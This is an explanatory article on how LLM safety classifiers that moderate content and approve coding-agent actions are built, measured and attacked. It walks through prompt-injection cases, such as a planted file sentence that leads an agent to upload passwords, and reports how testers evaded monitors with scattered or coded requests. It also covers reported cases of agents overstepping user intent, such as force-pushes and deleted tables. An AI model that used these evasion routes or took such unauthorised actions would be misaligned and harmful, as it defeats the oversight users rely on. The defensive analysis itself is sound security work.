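# Filtering and masking the input of language-model safety classifiers against prompt injection

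## What a safety classifier reads and how hostile text reaches it

A safety classifier is a model that reads a piece of text, or a description of an action that a program is about to take, and returns a verdict such as "allow" or "block". Online platforms use classifiers to find abusive posts, and AI companies use them to stop dangerous requests and to check what automated assistants do on people's computers. Many classifiers are now large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The operator gives the model rules written in plain language and the text to be checked, then asks for a verdict.

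The text a safety classifier reviews often comes from someone who wants a particular verdict, and a language model can follow instructions that appear anywhere in its input. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text into a model's input so that the model follows it or makes a mistake because of it, against the intent of whoever deployed the model. Untrusted text is any text that an attacker could have written or altered, such as a web page, a file, an email or a user's post, though most of it is harmless.

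### Two uses

Older safety classifiers learn from thousands of texts that developers have labeled safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is not given the policy behind the labels and has to infer it from the examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a written policy along with the content to classify, and return a conclusion with their reasoning. An operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models, which are also slower and more expensive to run. The policy-reading models are also open to a different kind of attack. A small trained filter has blind spots, but it does not follow instructions. A model that applies a written policy has to be good at following instructions, so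 it may also follow those an attacker writes.

In content moderation, the more familiar use, the classifier reads a forum post, a message to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply, and predicts whether it breaks a rule.

The newer use is approving the actions of an agent, a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or browsing. The agent requests an action (a tool call) and gets text back (a tool result). A classifier can rule on each call before it runs, as in the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that rules on every request to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex may work freely. It weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy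 and the likely impact, and it approves some risky-looking actions because the user explicitly asked for them. The reviewer therefore often needs context beyond the command itself, and that context can include more untrusted text.

### What the prompt contains

Two examples will recur. In the first, a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The agent opens a project file in which an outsider has planted a sentence telling the reader to send the project's passwords to a web address for checking. The agent then proposes a command that uploads them. In the second, a forum member reports an abusive message she received, quotes it in full and asks the moderators to act. The forum forbids abuse, but she did not write the abusive words in her post, and blocking it would silence her complaint. A classifier could also make the opposite mistake and allow abuse that someone has disguised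 as a report.

In both cases the classifier's prompt (its whole input) has up to three parts.

| Part of the prompt | Upload by the coding agent | Forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Block transfers of secrets to outside addresses | Block abuse, allow posts that report it |
| Trusted context | The developer's request, a list of the company's own domains | Little or nothing |
| Material under review | The upload command, perhaps with the file the agent had read | The whole post, quotation included |

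OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends dividing the policy into four sections: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violating from acceptable content, and short examples close to the boundary. The policy goes in the system message, the part of the input reserved for the operator. The content under review goes in the user message, and the verdict can be a single character, 1 for a violation and 0 for none. Moderation prompts can be much shorter. A sample in Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* contains one line saying that a user submitted the content, the content itself between a pair of tags, and a request to classify whether it refers to harmful, illegal or explicit activities.

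A classifier that approves actions needs more input. The template in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* has slots for what counts as trusted in the user's environment, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to allow. Codex sends its reviewer the planned action and recent context, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. In a coding session, "recent context" could include both the developer's own words and the contents of every file the agent has just opened, which deserve very different amounts of trust.

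The three parts look separate on the page, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens. Software often fills a template by pasting strings into it. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) describes this practice as typical and fragile, including for spam and harm classifiers that attackers try to fool.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database engine treats commands and data differently, so a programmer can send them separately and the engine will never run the data. A language model makes no such distinction, because it only predicts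 the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should aim to make attacks less likely and less damaging.

Role tags do not always determine which role a model assigns to text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe system text, user text and tool output as a single stream that tags divide into roles. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to tell which role the model assigned to a stretch of text. Text that sounded like a user registered mostly as user text, even inside tool tags. Besides obeying a stray command, a safety classifier can judge a different passage from the one the operator meant, as Kanwat (2026) found in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*.

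### Who attacks what

Sometimes the attacker is the author of the text under review. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in his CV asking for approval, knowing that the recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A forum member who wants an abusive post to stay up also writes the text that the model reviews.

In the upload example, by contrast, the developer means no harm, and the hostile text arrives in a file that a third party tampered with. Anthropic draws a similar line between direct injection, where the user is the adversary, and indirect injection, where a trusted user's model reads somebody else's content. These labels fit classifiers a little awkwardly. David C calls the CV case indirect because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system, although the candidate wrote the text that the model is judging. For a defender, it matters more whether the hostile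 text is what the classifier has to judge or only accompanies it. An operator can consider leaving out an accompanying file, but a classifier has to read the post it is moderating.

Attacking an agent is also different from attacking the classifier that monitors it. The planted sentence in the upload example hijacks the agent, but the classifier can still block the upload. The attacker gets the passwords only if the classifier allows the upload, either because text aimed at the classifier misleads it or because the proposed command looks harmless.

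Google's Chrome browser illustrates the two targets. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the browser agent's planner model reads web pages and is therefore exposed to whatever they contain. A separate critic approves or rejects each step but receives only metadata about the proposed action, so a malicious page can reach it only through what the planner proposes. Anthropic warns that an injection that takes over the main agent still has some chance of getting past the classifier too. Attacking a content moderation classifier is easier because there is no agent to hijack first and one wrong verdict is enough.

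Trębacz and colleagues report that the Codex reviewer correctly denied 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads. They also report that human and automated testers who looked for weaknesses found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The second result better indicates how the reviewer would perform against a determined attacker, though they give no rate for it.

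### Counting the errors

Two rates measure a classifier's performance on ordinary inputs. The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous items it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Each rate is a share of a different group, so the two are easy to misread when one group is tiny.

The dangerous group is usually tiny. Bullying and harassment made up 0.14–0.15% of content views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2021, according to Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021). For agents, Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot in which 720 of 10,000 Codex actions needed review and the reviewer denied 7.

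Anthropic published error rates for its action classifier, which has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first one flags. The false-positive rates come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and the miss rates come from 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The lower three rows of the table apply those rates to a hypothetical 10,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous.

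| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions blocked, of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmless actions blocked, of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | about 1% | about 17% |

If a share *p* of items is dangerous, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]. When *p* is very small, this share depends mostly on *f*. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, five in six blocks stop harmless actions. Eliminating every miss would add fewer than two correct blocks for the full system, whereas halving its false-positive rate would spare 20 harmless actions.

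This matters because people who see mostly false alarms stop paying attention. Claude Code users approve 93% of manual permission prompts, and Anthropic describes approval fatigue among them. Trębacz and colleagues saw frustrated users switch protection off or write very broad exceptions. Misses still matter, since one leaked password file can do more harm than a thousand needless interruptions. The miss rates are also uncertain because they come from only 52 cases, which involved an overeager agent and no attacker trying to fool the classifier.

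In large-scale moderation, the error rate also depends on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that about 1 in 10 removals was a mistake, but that mistaken removals made up fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all pieces of content people produced. For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct, of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures cover Meta's enforcement as a whole, so they cannot be compared directly with the rates of a single classifier.

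A third number, the bypass rate, is the share of harmful items flagged without an attack that pass once an attacker adds one. The definition Kanwat uses requires the harmful text to remain present and readable, so an attacker gets no credit for deleting it. The bypass rate can mislead by itself because it excludes items the classifier would have missed anyway. One model in that study missed 72% of harmful items with no attack, so its bypass rate describes only the remaining 28%. If attacks never make a classifier catch an item it would otherwise miss, the total miss rate under attack is *m* + (1 − *m*)*b*, where *m* is the miss rate without an attack and *b* is the bypass rate. With a 17% miss rate and a 50% bypass rate, 58.5% of harmful items get through.

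A bypass rate also applies only to the attack used to measure it. An adaptive attack, which is optimised against the specific defence, can succeed where a fixed list of known attacks fails.

### The order of the measures

An input meets the protective measures in roughly this order:

1. An exemption rule, a fixed rule, lets certain inputs or actions pass without sending them to the classifier.
2. A first-stage filter, which is a cheap model or a quick model call, decides which of the rest get the expensive review.
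3. An injection detector looks for injected instructions in untrusted text. Whether the content or the action is harmful is not its question.
4. Source removal leaves every text of a given origin, such as all tool results, out of the classifier's input.
5. Quoted-text masking replaces quoted passages inside a text with a placeholder.
6. Marking keeps the remaining untrusted text visible and labels it as data, by delimiters, message roles or reserved tokens.

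Real systems change this order. In Claude Code, the injection detector scans a tool result before the agent reads it, and so before the agent proposes anything based on it. Source removal also happens early there, because the fast first stage and the slower second stage read the same trimmed prompt.

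## Exempting low-risk inputs from review by fixed rules

An exemption rule is ordinary code that runs before the safety classifier and lets an input or action skip review if it meets a condition. A coding agent's operator might exempt every file read, and a forum might exempt every post from a moderator's account. Because the classifier doesn't run on exempt items, the operator avoids the cost of reviewing them and never blocks one by mistake, but also never catches a dangerous one.

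### Facts that a rule can rely on

Most rules check which tool the agent is calling, where the action takes effect, whether someone can undo it, or who sent the text. Such a check is safe only if the attacker cannot set the value being checked. A forum that exempts moderators should take the account name from the login session, because anyone can type "posted by a moderator" into a post. Even then, the rule exempts the whole post, including anything the moderator quotes from someone else.

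Rules that exempt writes based on file location can fail in a similar way. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so a write to a harmless-looking path can change a file elsewhere. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes a check that follows such links and prompts the user when the real target is a protected file.

Tool descriptions are less reliable. Agents often get tools from outside developers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to services. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description match its effects. A compromised tool could have a harmless-sounding name but a dangerous function. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires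 approval for a call if the tool's own description labels it destructive, even if it also labels it read-only. An attacker gains nothing by adding the destructive label but might benefit from omitting it, so a missing label is no evidence of safety.

The program around the model has to apply the rules. Anthropic notes that Claude Code enforces its permission rules itself, so instructions in a prompt cannot change what it allows. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, so a careless allow rule cannot override a deny rule.

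The safe default is to review any action that matches no rule, because otherwise every kind of action the rules' author failed to foresee would be exempt. Claude Code sends such actions to its classifier and denies them if no verdict comes back. Codex also refuses to run an action if its reviewer fails or times out. Yan's program, which sits between an agent and its tools, prompts the user when no rule applies or when it cannot determine what a tool does.

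### Claude Code's exempt tiers

Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers and sends only the third to the classifier. Tier 1 covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files, searching text and navigating code, along with whatever the user's own rules allow. Tier 2 covers writing and editing files inside the project directory. Anthropic says it exempts these edits because routine coding should not have to wait for a classifier, and because the developer can review them using version control software such as git, which records earlier versions of files. Tier 3 covers everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project.

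In the upload example, the agent opens the tampered file under tier 1, so the action classifier does not review the read. The injection detector still scans the file's contents. If the agent then edits the failing test, tier 2 exempts that edit from the classifier's review too. The upload is a shell command, so the classifier reviews it before it runs.

Some files inside a project control what other programs do. A shell start-up file, for example, contains commands that run whenever someone opens a terminal, so editing it can cause code to run later. Claude Code keeps a list of protected paths, including git's own directory, shell start-up files and most of the agent's configuration. In auto mode, it sends writes to these paths to the classifier even if a user's rule would allow them. It also asks the user the first time the agent reads a file outside the working directories, because reading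 a file can expose private data even though it changes nothing.

User-written rules are a greater risk. Someone tired of approval prompts can allow every command that starts with "python", but Python runs any program it is given, so the rule also allows code that deletes files or sends them to a stranger. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that allow all shell commands, script interpreters with a wildcard, or package managers' run commands, and it restores them when the session leaves that mode. Narrow rules, such as one for a project's test command, stay active. Anthropic describes its list of broad rules as best-effort and inevitably incomplete.

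These rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands by June 2026, that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had nearly equivalent interpreter rules, and that the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. Almost every rule writer had allowed arbitrary code in the first case, and about half had in the second. Either way, if the rules had stayed active, the riskiest commands of many users would have bypassed the classifier.

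Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file gave Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself with protections turned off.

### The sandbox boundary in Codex

Codex exempts actions from review based on what they can affect. By default, a command has no network access and can write only to the workspace, which consists of the current directory and temporary directories. The operating system enforces these limits, using Seatbelt on macOS and bwrap and seccomp on Linux. Within them, Codex reads and edits files and runs commands without review. If the user has turned on the Auto-review model, it reviews requests to go beyond these limits.

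This rule works even if the command is misread. A Python script that only rearranges project files runs without review, while one that contacts an outside server hits the boundary. The upload in the running example needs the network, so it triggers review no matter how the agent phrases the command. Rules that match command text are weaker because, as Anthropic warns, the shell may parse a command differently from Claude Code.

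The two products also exempt different actions from review. By default, Claude Code's classifier reviews a shell command that deletes half the project, whereas Codex would run it unreviewed because the damage stays in the workspace. Codex makes such damage easier to repair by keeping git's directory read-only, so a sandboxed command cannot erase the recorded history. It also recommends a read-only mode for folders without version control.

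In the snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the reviewer denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative after 4 of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Overall, Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode.

That reduction comes from the reviewer, because manual mode has the same sandbox and would have interrupted the user for each of the 720 actions that needed review. The exemption removed the need to review the other 9,280 actions, or 92.8%. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox setup.

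Companies can also exempt some commands that run outside the sandbox. OpenAI (2026) lets its own engineers' agents run certain read-only commands there without review, such as listing proposed code changes or inspecting servers. Its network policy allows known destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Administrators can also set requirements that users cannot override, which limits the damage from users' careless personal rules.

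### Misses and savings

Let *s* be the share of dangerous items that a rule exempts, and let *f* be the classifier's miss rate on the rest. (In the earlier formula for correct blocks, *f* was the false-positive rate.) All the exempt items get through, and so does a fraction *f* of the remaining 1 − *s*. The total miss rate is therefore

*M* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*.

If *s* = 5% and *f* = 17%, the miss rate Anthropic reports for its classifier, then 50 of every 1,000 dangerous actions skip review. The classifier misses about 162 of the other 950, so roughly 212 get through and *M* is about 21%.

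The exemption adds *s*(1 − *f*) to the miss rate, here a little over 4 percentage points. No improvement to the classifier can bring *M* below *s*. If the classifier missed only 1%, the same exemption would raise the total to almost 6% and cause most of the misses, even if it hardly mattered with a weaker classifier.

The matching cost formula uses *e*, the share of all items that the rule exempts. If one review costs *c*, the average review cost per item is

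*C* = (1 − *e*)*c*.

With *e* = 92.8%, as in the Codex snapshot, review takes 7.2% of the resources needed to review everything. A good rule has a high *e* and a low *s*. OpenAI's figures give *e* but not *s*, because nobody counted the dangerous actions inside the sandbox.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a review costs one cent, and a rule exempts 90% of all actions and 5% of the dangerous ones. The operator saves $90, but with *f* at 17%, the rule also causes 0.415 extra misses on average. Ignoring delays and false alarms, the exemption saves money overall if the average extra miss does less than about $217 of damage. A bad edit that a developer soon notices could cost less than that, but a leaked password file could cost far more. Whether to exempt actions therefore depends on the kind of harm they could do as well as its probability.

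In an independent test of Claude Code, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old files or cancelling stale jobs on a shared cluster. They then checked each of the 253 actions that changed something against a list of what the user had authorised.

| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
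| Total | 142 | 111 |
| Exempt as file edits | 51 (35.9%) | 42 (37.8%) |
| Sent to the classifier | 91 | 69 |
| Classifier's errors | 64 missed (70.3%) | 22 blocked (31.9%) |
| Overall error rate | 81.0% | 19.8% |

With *s* = 35.9% and *f* = 70.3%, the formula gives the measured 81.0%. The exemption lowered the overall false-positive rate from 31.9% to 19.8%, because harmless edits that skipped review could not become false alarms. But the rule exempted dangerous and harmless actions at almost the same rate, so it did nothing to separate them in this test. Even so, the classifier's own errors account for 64 of the 115 misses.

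These rates do not predict ordinary use, because Ji and colleagues designed the test to probe the limits of what a user had authorised and ran it on one model with simulated tools. They also warn against comparing the result directly with Anthropic's 17%.

Yan's user study suggests a much smaller *s* when people write cautious rules. Participants without a software background set one rule for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money, and then supervised a simulated agent that sometimes overstepped its task. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, only 15 did so automatically under an "allow" rule. The 140 rules imply 35 participants, each of whom faced 7 overreaching actions, so *s* was 15 out of 245, or about 6%. Participants approved most of the other overreaching actions when asked.

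Neither value of *s* applies to an attacker who knows the rules, because they would deliberately choose exempt actions. For any harm that can be done with exempt actions alone, *s* is effectively 100%.

### Harm that starts in the exempt region

Besides saving money, exemption keeps some hostile text away from the classifier when it reviews later actions, since its prompt often includes earlier steps. Claude Code leaves exempt file reads and searches out of that prompt. The Codex reviewer typically receives relevant tool outputs, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, so text from an exempt read can still reach it. Exemption does not help against a hostile item that is itself exempt, because that item is certain to pass, whereas the classifier might have caught it.

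The main objection is that an exempt step can do harm directly or prepare a harmful later step. Ji and colleagues observed direct harm with no attacker involved. When the agent could not find the usual command for managing jobs or stored files, it edited the project file that recorded their state. The classifier reviews such commands, but the edits were exempt, and they accounted for 49 of the 78 misses in the file clean-up task. The simulation used the state file in place of a real system. On a real cluster, editing a local list would not usually cancel a colleague's job, but if a project's files define live infrastructure, an edit can have real effects once someone applies it.

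Anthropic relies on version control to deal with bad edits. This works well for source code that a developer reads before using, but less well, as Ji and colleagues argue, during a long automated session, when nobody may look at the changes until much later. Version control also cannot restore work that nobody had committed, or undo what another program did after reading the changed file.

Reviewing the later step covers more cases. If the agent writes a harmful script and then runs it, Anthropic tells its classifier to judge the script's contents along with the command. But the later step may be exempt too. A user may have allowed the project's test command, which runs whatever the test files contain, and the agent can edit those files under tier 2. The agent can then run new code without any review, even though each exemption looks reasonable on its own. The developer may also be the one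 who runs the altered program, by hand. Anthropic covers part of this gap by having the classifier block commits and pushes of changes that would send secrets out when they run.

Even when a step is reviewed, the reviewer may not see all its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because the user had asked for exactly those commands. One ran a compiled deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. CAPER, a system that first runs a command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of its effects, blocked both. The sandbox run added about half a second per allowed command. The two cases were selected, so they show that review can miss such effects but not how often this matters.

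Sandboxing is the strongest of these replies because it contains damage even if every judgment about the command was wrong. But it doesn't protect the files inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model could act there in ways the reviewer never sees. A poisoned file also leaves the sandbox as soon as the developer uses it elsewhere.

A sandbox's permissions can also change. Anthropic calls sandboxes high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. If a Codex user turns on network access without domain restrictions, commands can make unrestricted outbound connections. The upload in the running example would then be within the sandbox's permissions and run without review.

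## Using a cheap first check to decide what gets full review

Actions that no rule exempts need different amounts of review. Listing the files in a folder is plainly harmless, while deleting a remote folder might require a close reading of what the user asked for. A two-stage classifier first runs a quick filter on all of these actions. Actions that the filter clears pass immediately, and those it flags go to a slower, more careful second stage, which decides whether to uphold or overrule the flag.

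The system therefore blocks an input only when both stages flag it. This causes fewer wrong blocks than the filter alone would, but more misses.

### A cautious filter and a shared prompt

Many classifiers return a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the classifier flags an input. A lower threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms. The operator can set a much lower threshold for a first-stage classifier than for one that works alone, because a false alarm in the first stage only triggers a full review and doesn't block the user.

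Claude Code's first stage returns only yes or no, so the wording of its instructions takes the place of a threshold. Anthropic tells it to "err on the side of blocking" and to answer with a single token, without reasoning. The second stage uses the same model and prompt, except that the final instruction asks for careful reasoning before the verdict.

Putting the instruction that differs between the two stages at the end of the prompt saves computation. A language model processes its prompt from left to right and can store the intermediate results for each token. If a later call to the same model begins with the same text, it can reuse those results up to the first token that differs. The second stage can therefore reuse the stored results for almost its entire prompt and spend new computation mainly on its reasoning. If the changed instruction came first, nothing after it would be reusable.

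A smaller model in the first stage would use less compute per token, but two different models cannot share a cache. Sharing a cache makes most sense when the prompt is long and the reasoning is short, as might happen after hours of a coding session.

### What each stage contributed in auto mode

Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation used 10,000 real tool calls, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The overeager actions came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The synthetic attempts included web requests that carried sensitive files, pushes to untrusted code repositories and passwords embedded in web addresses. Many were disguised. The upload in the running example belongs to this synthetic group.

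The first two rows below are Anthropic's results. The last row, calculated from them by division, is the second stage's error rate on only the actions that reached it.

| | Real tool calls (false positives) | Overeager actions (misses) | Synthetic data theft (misses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Second stage on what it received | 4.7% | 11.1% | 4.0% |

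The first stage flagged 982 of the 1,000 synthetic data-theft attempts, and the second stage wrongly cleared 39 of those. On both dangerous datasets, the second stage caused more of the final misses than the first. It accounted for about 10 percentage points of the 17% miss rate on overeager actions and about 4 points of the 5.7% miss rate on data theft.

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means about nine misses, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data) runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the second stage's own 11.1% is roughly 5% to 23%. The first stage's 6.6% is odd because it comes to 3.4 cases out of 52. It may be an average over repeated runs, but Anthropic does not explain it. The synthetic result has a much narrower interval, 4.4% to 7.3%, although generated attempts may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones. The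 52 cases also leave out any overstep that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or overwritten history, but judged that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier counted that as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared record of changes. In other cases it treated an earlier approval as permission for a similar action later.

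Only the second stage writes out its reasoning, so this account presumably describes that stage's mistakes. Its job is to find good reasons to release flagged actions, so it can mistake a loosely worded request for one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Error rates and cost of two stages

Let *m*₁ and *f*₁ be the first stage's miss rate and false-positive rate. Let *m*₂ and *f*₂ be the second stage's rates on the items that the first stage flagged. A dangerous item gets through if the first stage misses it, or if the first stage catches it and the second releases it. A harmless item gets blocked only if both stages flag it. The total miss rate *M* and false-positive rate *F* are therefore

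*M* = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂

*F* = *f*₁*f*₂.

For overeager actions, Anthropic's figures give an *M* of 6.6% + 93.4% × 11.1%, or 17%, and an *F* of 8.5% × 4.7%, or 0.4%. As with an exemption rule, *M* can't be lower than *m*₁.

Testing the second stage separately on a general dataset gives the wrong error rates for these formulas, since the second stage sees only the items that the first stage flags. If both stages tend to miss the same dangerous items, *m*₂ will be lower than such a test suggests, because the hardest items never reach the second stage. If both raise false alarms on the same harmless items, *f*₂ will be higher. An operator therefore wants the two stages to miss the same dangerous items but raise false alarms on different harmless ones.

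For cost, let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the price of one run of each stage, and let *p* be the share of items that are dangerous. The first stage flags a share *q* of all items:

*q* = *p*(1 − *m*₁) + (1 − *p*)*f*₁

and the average cost per item is

*C* = *c*₁ + *q**c*₂.

Suppose the second stage uses 20 times as much compute per action as the first, and 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the first-stage rates from the overeager and ordinary datasets, the filter flags about 859 actions. The first stage uses 10,000 units of compute, and the second uses about 17,200 (859 × 20). The total of about 27,200 is 14% of the 200,000 units needed to fully review every action.

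Because *p* is tiny, *q* almost equals *f*₁, and the cost depends on how many harmless items the filter flags.

| Share flagged | Average cost per item | Share of the cost of reviewing everything in full |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 6% |
| 8.6% | 2.7 | 14% |
| 25% | 6 | 30% |
| 50% | 11 | 55% |
| 95% | 20 | 100% |

If the first stage sends more than 95% of inputs to the second, the filter uses more compute than it saves. These figures don't include savings from caching the prompt. If rereading the prompt takes about as much compute as one run of the first stage, caching saves at most 1 of the second stage's 20 units. If the second stage used only twice as much compute as the first, caching would save half of the second stage's compute.

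Measurements from another Anthropic system, Constitutional Classifiers, fit the formula well. The system monitors conversations with a chatbot and blocks answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version whose first stage used about a third as much compute as its second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average compute is therefore 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43, of a second-stage run, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, the same share the paper reports.

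The full system used 5.4 times less compute than the single large classifier it replaced. Most of that saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which alone reduced compute threefold. Adding the first stage reduced it by a further factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 the formula predicts. Even a perfect threshold could not save much more with this first stage, so the operator would need a filter that uses less compute.

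### Topic classifiers

A first check can use less compute if its question is easier. OpenAI's system for ChatGPT agent, a model that browses and runs code for its users, first checks only whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines which part, if any, of a written list of biological threats the text falls under, and whether the user may see the text. According to the system card OpenAI published in July 2025, both checks cover all of the agent's traffic, including user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

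OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. In testing on data resembling real traffic, it caught 96.0%, and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology. The other 26.3% of flags triggered unnecessary runs of the reasoning model but did not block anyone by themselves. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set, and 64.7% of its flags were correct.

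Neither catch rate gives a miss rate for ordinary use, and their product, about 80%, is not a reliable estimate of how much dangerous content the pipeline catches. The 96.0% measures how well the first tier recognises biology, and a dangerous request could be easier or harder to recognise than an average biology question. The hard test set also included jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor.

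A user who claims to be a vaccine researcher might persuade a model that a request is harmless, but a topic filter still sends the request to the second tier because it is about biology. The filter is weaker against text that no longer looks like biology. Cunningham and colleagues found that people testing an older version of Constitutional Classifiers got past it by scattering a request through unrelated material or by having the chatbot answer in coded language. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, each of which worked across many requests, on early versions of OpenAI's safeguards. The institute had access to the monitor's reasoning and policy text, which an ordinary attacker would lack, and OpenAI patched all seven.

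OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity, with a second tier similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It gives no accuracy figures for either tier. Cybersecurity is probably a worse subject for a topic filter, since programmers often ask legitimate questions about it and each one would go to the second tier.

### Probes on a model's internal activations

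The filters that need the least computation reuse numbers that the monitored model has already computed. As the model reads a request and writes its answer, it produces long lists of these numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

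A probe that scores a conversation token by token is hard to train because the label "harmful" applies to the whole conversation, and its opening may be innocent. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word cannot raise a flag. They also focus training on the places where the probe gives the highest harm scores, so it isn't trained to flag an innocent opening. Both changes lowered the rate of successful attacks. On about 7,000 conversations with human testers, their best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

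Long inputs are another problem. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly ordinary code, with a short request buried in it. The table compares two of their probes with Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

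| | Flash as classifier | Linear probe, averaged over the input | Probe using the highest local average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long inputs missed | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.7% | 47.6% | 42.5% |

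The simple probe missed nearly every attack in long inputs because averaging over a million tokens dilutes the few that matter. The better probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. This can produce false alarms, because a longer harmless input has more stretches that could score high. One of the other designs flagged 82% of long harmless inputs.

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. These weights suit a probe that acts alone on traffic that is almost entirely harmless. A first stage should use different weights, because its false alarms lead to a second review, while the inputs it misses get no further review.

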